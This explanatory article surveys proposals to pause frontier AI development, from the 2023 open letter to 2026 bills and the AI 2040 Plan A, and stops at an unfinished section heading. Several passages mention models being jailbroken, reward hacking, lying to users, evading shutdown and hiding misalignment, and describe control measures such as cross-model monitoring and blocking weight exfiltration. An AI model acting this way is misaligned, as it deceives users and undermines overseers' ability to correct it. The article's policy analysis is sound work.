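# Rapid AI capability gains and the case for pausing development

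## What a pause in AI development means and how the demand arose

A pause in AI development is a halt to work that makes frontier models more capable, while existing models stay in use. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Calls for a pause first drew wide attention in March 2023. They have returned in 2026 in several forms, from a permanent ban on the most advanced systems to a short delay each time a company finishes a new model.

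The models have become more capable in the meantime. "AI is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain," wrote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei dated a sharp acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. He attributed it mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Some of the gains are capability jumps, meaning they are larger than the earlier trend predicted. Analysts measure a jump in months of ordinary progress, so a model whose abilities arrive six months ahead of the trend represents a six-month jump.

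Many AI companies openly say they want to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Governments therefore have to settle whether development should stop, for how long, and who decides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to leaving that decision to Amodei, whose company was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

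### How companies make a frontier model, and what a pause could halt

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through automated training, not by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions.

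The first stage is pretraining. Developers feed the network an enormous body of text, piece by piece, and at each point the network predicts what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of pieces, the model has broad knowledge and fluent language, but it is not yet very good at following instructions or finishing tasks. A large pretraining run uses many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

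The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers set the model tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Much of a current model's skill at long reasoning and at working alone with software tools comes from this stage. Developers also use it to pursue alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend. As Scher and colleagues point out, no one can manually adjust the weights to give a model a particular goal.

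Deployment is the use of the finished model. Companies commonly use a new model internally before releasing it to customers, and even a model that is never released can write code and run experiments for its successor. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a spectrum of such uses. At the mundane end, companies have for years had models write code for filtering training data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, with no human intervening or understanding the result.

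A pause could take hold at several of these points. Large training runs are the most visible target because they need so much compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of technical controls, chip tracing and legal powers that would block training runs above an agreed size.

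A cap on training compute would not be a full pause, however. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained under the cap. Stopping that improvement would also require restricting capability research, which is much harder to observe than a data center.

Governments could instead stop the production of chips or the construction of data centers. This would take effect slowly, since existing chips would keep running. If training stops but chip production continues, the result is a compute overhang, which is computing power that builds up during a pause and allows faster progress when it ends. Halting only releases would keep new models from the public, but companies could still use them internally, including to build the next ones.

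### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known demand for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on March 22, 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

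The signatories also called on labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The protocols would be strict enough that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would meanwhile set up regulators for AI, track large pools of computing power and establish liability for harm. By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers in the field. A few early signatures were false because the letter spread on social media before the institute was ready to verify signatures.

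Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that under the pause, products already on the market would stay there and most AI research would continue. Because "more powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed meaning, the institute's staff suggested using training compute as the measure. They conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. As a precedent, they cited biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA before the 1975 Asilomar conference drew up rules for resuming them.

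Within a week of the letter, an advocacy group called the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO had called on governments to enact a global ethical framework for AI. But no leading company paused as the letter had asked, and no government imposed a moratorium. Looking back in 2026, Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

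### Types of pause

Later in 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorted their views into five groups.

The letter asked for a simple pause, a stop of six months or some other set time. The organizers could not find a participant to defend this option, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month pause might have no effect.

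Advocates of a surgical pause wanted to choose its timing and length more carefully. Development would stop just before AI became dangerous, when alignment researchers would have the most advanced models to study. The pause would last slightly less than the leader's lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability. If the West were about to develop dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could pause for a little under two years. A single leading company could also pause alone by using up its own lead. But nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how long the lead is.

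David Manheim favored a regulatory pause, which would halt development until governments had set up an agency resembling the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency would approve small models with little scrutiny and test frontier models for signs of danger. Rob Bensinger and others defended a total stop, an option that appeals to people who expect advanced models to deceive their examiners or to be dangerous even during testing. Nora Belrose opposed any pause and predicted that one would backfire. Manheim was surprised by how misleading the terms had been, because he thought many opponents were attacking something other than what supporters meant.

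Asking how a given pause would end clears up much of the confusion. A fixed-term pause ends on a date the parties set when it begins. A conditional pause ends only when a stated condition is met, for example when a regulator is ready or researchers have shown that development can proceed safely. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for the test that must be passed before the parties loosen an agreed limit on AI. A permanent ban has no such test.

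People also use "conditional" for a pause that begins when a condition is met, and some company policies include this kind of pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's promise to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot mitigate.

Pacing slows frontier development without halting it. One way to do this is a waiting period, a set number of days during which a company may not use a new model to make later models more capable.

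### The proposals of 2026

Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described a federal moratorium on AI data centers until national safeguards exist. On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before.

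Pressure also came from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, but did not ask for a pause itself. They argued that competition deters any one company or country from slowing down alone. Some executives have also made their support for a pause conditional on others joining. According to a bill text from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too.

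Amodei's first essay followed in September, and by Karpf's account both Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favorably. The White House took a different position in its accord with the technology companies that month. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

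On November 30, Amodei proposed the waiting period and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI favors limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but wants to keep building smarter AI. The company offered its proposal as a starting point for shared AI safety standards.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has offered two of the proposals below. The first, Plan A, comes from its *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. On December 1, Lifland, writing for the group, recommended the second, an immediate pause. The table also includes the 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues because it remains the most detailed design for a halt.

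| Proposal | Type | Who stops | What stops | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, ban | Permanent ban | Any person or entity under US law | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Permanently | Nothing |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Conditional pause | AI developers under US law | Advanced AI development | No set term | A federal regulator with clear rules and model reviews |
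| Scher and colleagues | Conditional pause | A coalition led by the US and China | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research toward superintelligence | Potentially decades | Ability to develop superintelligence safely |
| Data center moratorium, Office of Senator Bernie Sanders | Conditional pause on compute | Data center developers in the US | AI data centers | No set term | Strong national safeguards |
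| Immediate pause, Lifland | Conditional pause | The US first | AI research and development | As long as talks with China need | An international slowdown deal, or the failure of talks |
| Finke | Fixed term, then conditions | Signatory states, assumed to be NATO members and China | Training above a compute cap | A fixed first period | Conditions from a new organization |
| Plan A, AI Futures Project | Planned dates | The US and China | The creation of superintelligence | Ten years, from 2030 to 2040 | The plan's schedule |
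| Waiting period, Amodei | Pacing | Frontier AI companies | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | Expiry, unless an agency extends it |
| White House accord, Basu | No pause | No one | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Proposals define "superintelligence" differently. Sanders and Casar would apply the term to a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower threshold than the usual one. Their permanent ban could therefore cover systems whose development others would pause temporarily.

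The individual plans reflect four positions. Scher and colleagues would stop frontier development now and resume only when it can be shown to be safe. Supporters of planned dates, who use Plan A as their worked example, would hold development back on a timetable and use the years for alignment research. Amodei and others who favor pacing would keep training new models but slow capability growth. Opponents of a pause, from Belrose in 2023 to the White House in 2026, would let development continue.

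## The case for stopping now until safety is shown

Supporters of an immediate halt want companies to stop frontier development now and to restart it only on evidence that it can proceed safely. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are passing human level quickly.
2. Nobody can say in advance which new model will be dangerous.
3. Nobody knows how to keep a system much smarter than people under control.
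4. Wrongly continuing would cost far more than wrongly stopping.

If all four premises are true, waiting for a clear sign of danger is a mistake, since the first clear sign could be a disaster that nobody can undo. The argument depends most on the premise about control. If people had a reliable way to control superintelligence, they could live with fast and unpredictable progress and correct a wrong decision to continue. They might not get a second chance without one, which is why wrongly continuing looks so much worse than wrongly stopping.

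Scher and colleagues make the argument at length. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, and in November 2025 they drafted an international agreement that would halt development.

### The premises and their weak points

In the five or so years to 2025, AI went from systems that could not hold a conversation to models that solved hard exam questions. Scher and colleagues worry most about the automation of AI research itself, for which some independent experts gave median dates between 2028 and 2033. After that, AI systems might produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios. AGI usually means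 AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains.

The weak point in this argument is the gap between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Scher and colleagues themselves concede that nobody knows how many years separate today's best models from superintelligence. If it would take decades, halting today would give up a great deal of useful progress before the danger starts.

Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, and nobody knows what scale of training would produce them, so they would set the limits low. They want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control running models as well as training new ones, which takes more invasive measures. Delay also makes enforcement harder because AI chips spread to more places, and governments that come to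 see the strategic value of superintelligence may build secret facilities, which probably do not exist yet.

But this kind of uncertainty cannot show that now is the time to stop. It was just as great at the time of the March 2023 open letter. Companies have since trained much stronger models, and humanity is still in charge. Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that surviving past advances does not show where the danger begins, but they could have said the same in 2023. To explain why this year is different, they need the premise about speed, especially the claim that AI is close to automating its own development.

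Scher and colleagues argue that nobody could control a superintelligence. Their first reason is that no one can tell from a model's weights why it made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Their second is that developers have failed at easier problems. Users can still "jailbreak" frontier models by wording requests so that the models produce what their developers tried to prevent. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks, which is called reward hacking, and sometimes lie to users, despite developers' best efforts to stop it. If companies cannot fix these problems in systems that people can still correct, Scher and colleagues see little reason to expect them to succeed with systems that people cannot correct.

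This is an argument from analogy, and Scher and colleagues say they do not defend the claim in full. A jailbroken chatbot proves that training does not fully fix a model's behavior, but not that a more capable model would try to seize power. An alternative to stopping is to have AI models do the alignment research. OpenAI once had a team for this, and it is a key focus of Anthropic's alignment scientists. Scher and colleagues doubt the plan because early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones to help means taking on more of the same risk. The early systems would also have to be either aligned already or useful despite being misaligned, and it would be hard to justify confidence in either. They allow that the plan might work if companies became far more cautious, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

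The premise about costs is easiest to examine as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if development continues and *q* the probability if it halts. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the halt, including delayed medicines and lost growth. Stopping is then worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Because *L* is large, a small difference between *p* and *q* is enough. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, before counting future generations. Scher and colleagues use a figure of 10% for the risk and call it unacceptable. They note that nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

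Estimates of *p* are easy to find. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Yoshua Bengio has said 20%. These are personal judgments, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. More importantly, the decision depends on the difference between *p* and *q*, and these estimates cover only *p*. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%, as high as many supporters of a halt would, and still prefers slowing down to stopping. If only the careful developers stopped, *q* could end up as high as *p*, or higher. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months,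 so they insist on a global halt.

### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

The United States and China would form the coalition's first Executive Council, and other powerful states could join the council later. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither.

The upper limit is strict. OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-R1 only slightly less, so the agreement would bar anyone from training either again. People could keep using both, along with other existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the training compute of models already in use partly because they expect better algorithms and data to make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP much more productive by the time an agreement takes effect.

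The same expectation explains the most controversial part of the draft, its restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If algorithm research continued at that rate, a capability that now requires a run at the upper limit would require a hundredth of the compute, only 10²² FLOP, in a little over four years, and developers could reach it without permission. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough.

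Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so much less compute that limits on training runs would not cover it.

The coalition would therefore outlaw research toward more capable general AI and research that would help developers evade inspection. Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars could continue. In monitored training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea"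 and hope to keep the ban narrow. That may be difficult, because a better way to train a network for driving may also be a better way to train a language model. Inspectors would then have to judge methods by uses their inventors never intended.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They doubt it would be enough, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and a plan that assumes alignment is easy fails if it turns out to be hard. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would still want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power in a few hands. Scher and colleagues therefore designed the agreement to last for decades if necessary, while leaving leaders free to choose a shorter halt. They list an alignment field with a years-long record of success among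 the evidence that might justify lifting it.

Scher and colleagues also concede several weaknesses in the agreement. Because it leaves existing chips in place, a country that broke it openly could move fast. Destroying the chips and the factories would give the world perhaps a decade of warning, but they judged that too costly. The agreement would also give up beneficial uses of more advanced AI and end the American lead, and its monitoring powers could serve an authoritarian government. They respond to this last concern by arguing that superintelligence built on the present course would give far more power to perhaps one to ten people.

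The draft's upper limit is also becoming outdated. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025. If algorithms have kept improving threefold a year since then, a developer could match it today with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the upper limit. At that rate, a limit meant to be safely below the 2025 frontier would now permit models better than some that were near it. Scher and colleagues expected something like this and cautioned that the agreement would probably suffice "if implemented soon". They also acknowledged that the political will was missing and proposed starting with transparency measures, then building up to the full agreement in stages.

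### The Statement on Superintelligence

The agreement is an attempt to work out how to implement the one-sentence demand in the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed the statement along with Bengio and many others. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus and public support, so scientists could not lift the ban on their own.

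*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the proposed moratorium on data centers, quotes both this statement and the 2023 letter. The 2023 letter set a minimum period and named a model that companies should not exceed, while the 2025 statement did neither. The 2025 demand therefore cannot expire before the research is done, but it leaves open how close to superintelligence companies may go. Someone who believes that developers can tell when they are getting close could sign the statement and keep training frontier models. Anyone who thinks developers can't tell will want a limit well short of superintelligence, and this reasoning leads Scher and colleagues to propose banning models that are already ordinary.

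### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Sanders told reporters that if company leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes supporting statements from an OpenAI safety researcher and from a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is an existential catastrophe.

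According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill has two definitions of the superintelligence it would ban. One covers AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, and the other covers AI that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. The first is narrower than the definition in the sponsors' earlier summary, which included AI that only matches people, but it would still cover AI that is barely better than people.

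Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. A literal ban on systems that can deceive might cover products millions of people already use, since Scher and colleagues count lying to users among the known faults of current models.

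The pause, a separate measure, would begin at once and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the upper limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A company could still train a new model the size of gpt-oss-120B. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model.

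According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

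So the bill would end its pause on an administrative condition, and a department can hire staff and publish rules before anyone has learned how to control a superintelligence. Companies could then resume frontier development under license and approach the banned level, which regulators would have to recognize before a company crossed it. If the premise about prediction is right, they may be unable to do so. The list of precursors looks like the sponsors' answer, since it would let the department act on earlier signs, but it works only if those signs reliably appear first and developers notice them.

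The bill also binds only the United States, although it directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. The week the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a global scheme to control AI. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Some safety advocates also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

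### Krueger's moratorium and public opinion

The November 2026 midterm elections gave supporters of a halt a new argument. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) called for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a nonprofit that warns the public about AI's risks, thinks a ban on new data centers would not go far enough. He wants to stop production of the chips that train AI and replace them with chips that can only run approved models.

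Krueger's evidence that the public would support this comes partly from election results. Of 41 ballot measures related to data centers, 40 went against the industry. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after a campaign focused on an immediate moratorium on data center construction. In New Hampshire, Governor Kelly Ayotte, a vulnerable incumbent, adopted the same demand and won reelection. These results are striking, but people often vote against data centers because they object to higher electricity bills or a large building nearby. Krueger grants that voters had such complaints but argues that they also wanted a pause on AI.

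Krueger writes that Americans of all political stripes favor a pause in AI development, citing September polling published by the Wall Street Journal and Politico. Most, including 70 percent of Democrats, would also support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. That support is remarkable because a unilateral pause is the version most open to the objection that China would catch up. But a pause until Congress acts is much closer to the Sanders–Casar bill than to a moratorium without an end date. Congress could act within months, while supporters of an open-ended moratorium would want the halt to continue until researchers had solved the problem of control. People who favor a pause in a poll would not necessarily accept decades without new frontier models.

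Some politicians already support a pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants her party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

### Whether a temporary halt would become permanent

Many people who could accept a pause worry that it would never end. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill is meant to be permanent, and the sponsors lost a potential ally over it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needs an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country "goes too far".

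A pause meant to be temporary could also last indefinitely by accident. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a Congress that refused to fund the new department, or a president who left its posts empty, could prolong the pause without any vote to extend it. The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence might never be met, because a determined minority of scientists can prevent a consensus and the public may never accept a machine smarter than everyone. Researchers also could not test methods for controlling superintelligence on an actual superintelligence while building one is illegal. They would have to extrapolate from weaker systems, and skeptics could always say that the extrapolation fails.

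Scher and colleagues worry more that a halt would end too soon. Countries outside the agreement might build superintelligence, or a member state might do so in secret. Leaders who suspected a secret project could decide that it was less risky to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. Every company that had stopped would also profit from starting again, which would add to the pressure to restart. The draft lets members loosen the training limits after it takes effect, and Scher and colleagues keep the Executive Council small so that few governments need to agree on a change. But with only two members at first, either Washington or Beijing might be able to hold up a restart that the other wanted.

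The risk that a halt becomes permanent counts against stopping because it could greatly increase *C*, the benefits that the halt would delay or prevent. A pause of a few years only delays benefits, and a small reduction in the risk of extinction easily outweighs that delay. A permanent halt would deny all later generations every cure and invention that more advanced AI would have produced. Supporters can answer that a mistaken halt can be reversed, while extinction cannot. But a halt can be reversed only while some government has both the authority and the motive to do it, so the terms for restarting need as much care as the terms for stopping.

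## The case for a pause with planned dates

The AI Futures Project has planned the restart of AI development in as much detail as the stop. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on July 9, narrates the years to 2040 and has more than a dozen supplements on how the policies would work. According to Lawfare, the group calls this method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail how events might unfold.

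In the story, the American government makes only wise choices, while China and everyone else follow their own interests. The AI Futures Project calls the result "the least bad plan we currently know of" but does not predict that it will happen. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed the group's head, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report in their write-up that Plan A's authors give something like it a 5 to 20% chance.

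### The timetable

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election and the United States proposes joint regulation to China in 2029. The Chinese government accepts, partly because it is losing the AI race and would gain from an enforced tie. The whole world then stops training new models while the governments negotiate the rules for resuming.

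| Stage | What stops | What continues | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial halt, around 2030 | All new training runs | Use of existing models | Agreement on joint rules for training |
| Shared ceiling, early 2030s | Training beyond an agreed level of capability | Training below that level, in inspected data centers | AI that matches top human experts at almost all tasks, around 2035 |
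| Main pause, from around 2035 | Nearly all increases in AI's cognitive abilities | Use of expert-level AI, alignment research, growth in chips and robots | Confidence that AI systems are fully aligned, around 2040 |
| Restart, around 2040 | Nothing | Development of superintelligence | Not applicable |

Plan A contains two pauses, with several years of pacing between them. During those years, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models, and both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the aim in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as going as fast as possible without compromising on safety.

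Life would change quickly even during the main pause. Governments cap the growth of chip and robot production, but the cap still allows fourfold growth a year. *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a detailed review, reports that American output in the scenario grows by a bit over 80% a year from 2033. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizen's dividend" gives everyone an income.

In 2040, governments hand aligned AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, so that no leader can start a war or seize power. People keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

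### How governments would count and inspect compute

Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so governments can control the supply of new chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) describes rules under which chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with their government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centers would have to be secure against cyberattack. Eventually, the chips would carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them.

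Inspectors trace older chips through sales records, and the owners move them to licensed sites that both countries can audit. Alexander reports an estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) invites more work on the remainder. The Plan A group estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal.

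Hidden compute matters less as declared compute grows. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, an author estimates that a covert project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. By 2032, the American cap alone is 5 billion, ten thousand times the hidden stock. The plan lets compute keep growing partly because the open projects should then stay far ahead of any secret one.

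### What research transparency requires

Companies would publish how they train their models, what they run in their research clusters and what values they try to instill, but customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could use this information to spot dangerous methods, and weaker companies and countries could use it to catch up with the leaders.

The weights would stay secret because users can easily strip the safeguards from a model whose weights they hold. A covert project could also start from such a model, and on the scenario's default path, expert-level AI arrives only two months before superintelligence.

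The authors also expect publication to slow research, since a company gains less from finding a better algorithm if it must share it. They would prefer progress to come from larger training runs, because a covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a data center. One commenter objected that researchers made most of AI's past advances while freely publishing their ideas, including the transformer. Another commenter said that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has since conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

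Regulators may struggle to slow algorithmic progress. In the scenario, governments argue over each suspect training method and ban those that most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the agreement then only gives strong countries better information for pressuring others. A commenter on the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a new technique. In this example, by the time American officials had investigated, rivals had copied the technique and nobody wanted a diplomatic fight. The commenter doubted that the system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

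### Whether 2035 and 2040 are binding dates

Both years in the plan are guesses at when the world would meet certain conditions. Rodriguez and Cox state that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. In the discussion under the announcement, a defender of the plan said that the scenario would stretch over more years if alignment took longer, and that the pause would have to start at a lower level of capability if developers could not keep expert-level AI under control. Alexander writes that superintelligence arrives so soon after the 2040 handover "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if it takes that long to be sure.

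Plan A is therefore a conditional pause with forecast dates, not a fixed-term pause. Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of the plan, suggested removing the dates because readers would fixate on 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that such a story needs dates and that critics would have mocked the plan for leaving them out.

But the group does not think governments have unlimited time. Arms treaties collapse, and Astral Codex Ten cites the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. The group calculates that a covert project would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so inspectors may eventually be unable to find dangerous projects. For these reasons, Alexander thinks governments should finish their work within a decade or two.

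If alignment is still unsolved in 2045 and the agreement is weakening, governments would have to restart development without knowing how to do so safely or rely on a deal that the authors expected to fail. They would also have to decide what counts as success. Alexander's standard is being "very certain" that AI systems are fully aligned, but much of the evidence would come from research by AI systems whose own alignment is in question.

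### Why the authors would stop at expert level

In this plan, the main reason to build expert-level AI is to use its labor for alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of human research alone probably would not solve alignment. A billion honest AI researchers, as capable as people and thinking a hundred times faster, might solve it in a few years. If governments stopped AI development at today's level, they would lose this help, and the agreement would still weaken over time.

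The upper limit comes from what the authors call control, security that works even if the AI is hostile. The AI systems would run in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Models from other companies and countries would monitor everything these systems did and report anything suspicious to people. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the authors would stop at about the most capable AI that they think people can safely use without trusting it.

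But confining an AI does not ensure that it does research honestly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues also work, expects people who study alignment with AI help to converge on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down. Kokotajlo partly shares Soares's worry, because a misaligned model could recognize that it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted Plan A.

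The authors also want people to enjoy the benefits of AI during the pause. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The citizen's dividend, which starts at tens of thousands of dollars a year, gives voters a reason to support the agreement. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that a complete halt would probably be less stable politically because the economy would grow much more slowly.

This political argument depends on a forecast of unusually fast growth. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that mainstream economists expect growth to continue at about 3% a year, and even the sympathetic reviewer expects only 30 to 60%. Mowshowitz thinks the plan would survive much weaker growth. That seems right for inspections and research rules, which do not depend on a boom, but a small dividend would win much less support. It also would not win over the leading AI companies, which the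 paper expects to oppose the plan strongly because it takes away their advantage over competitors.

### Whether the plan starts too late

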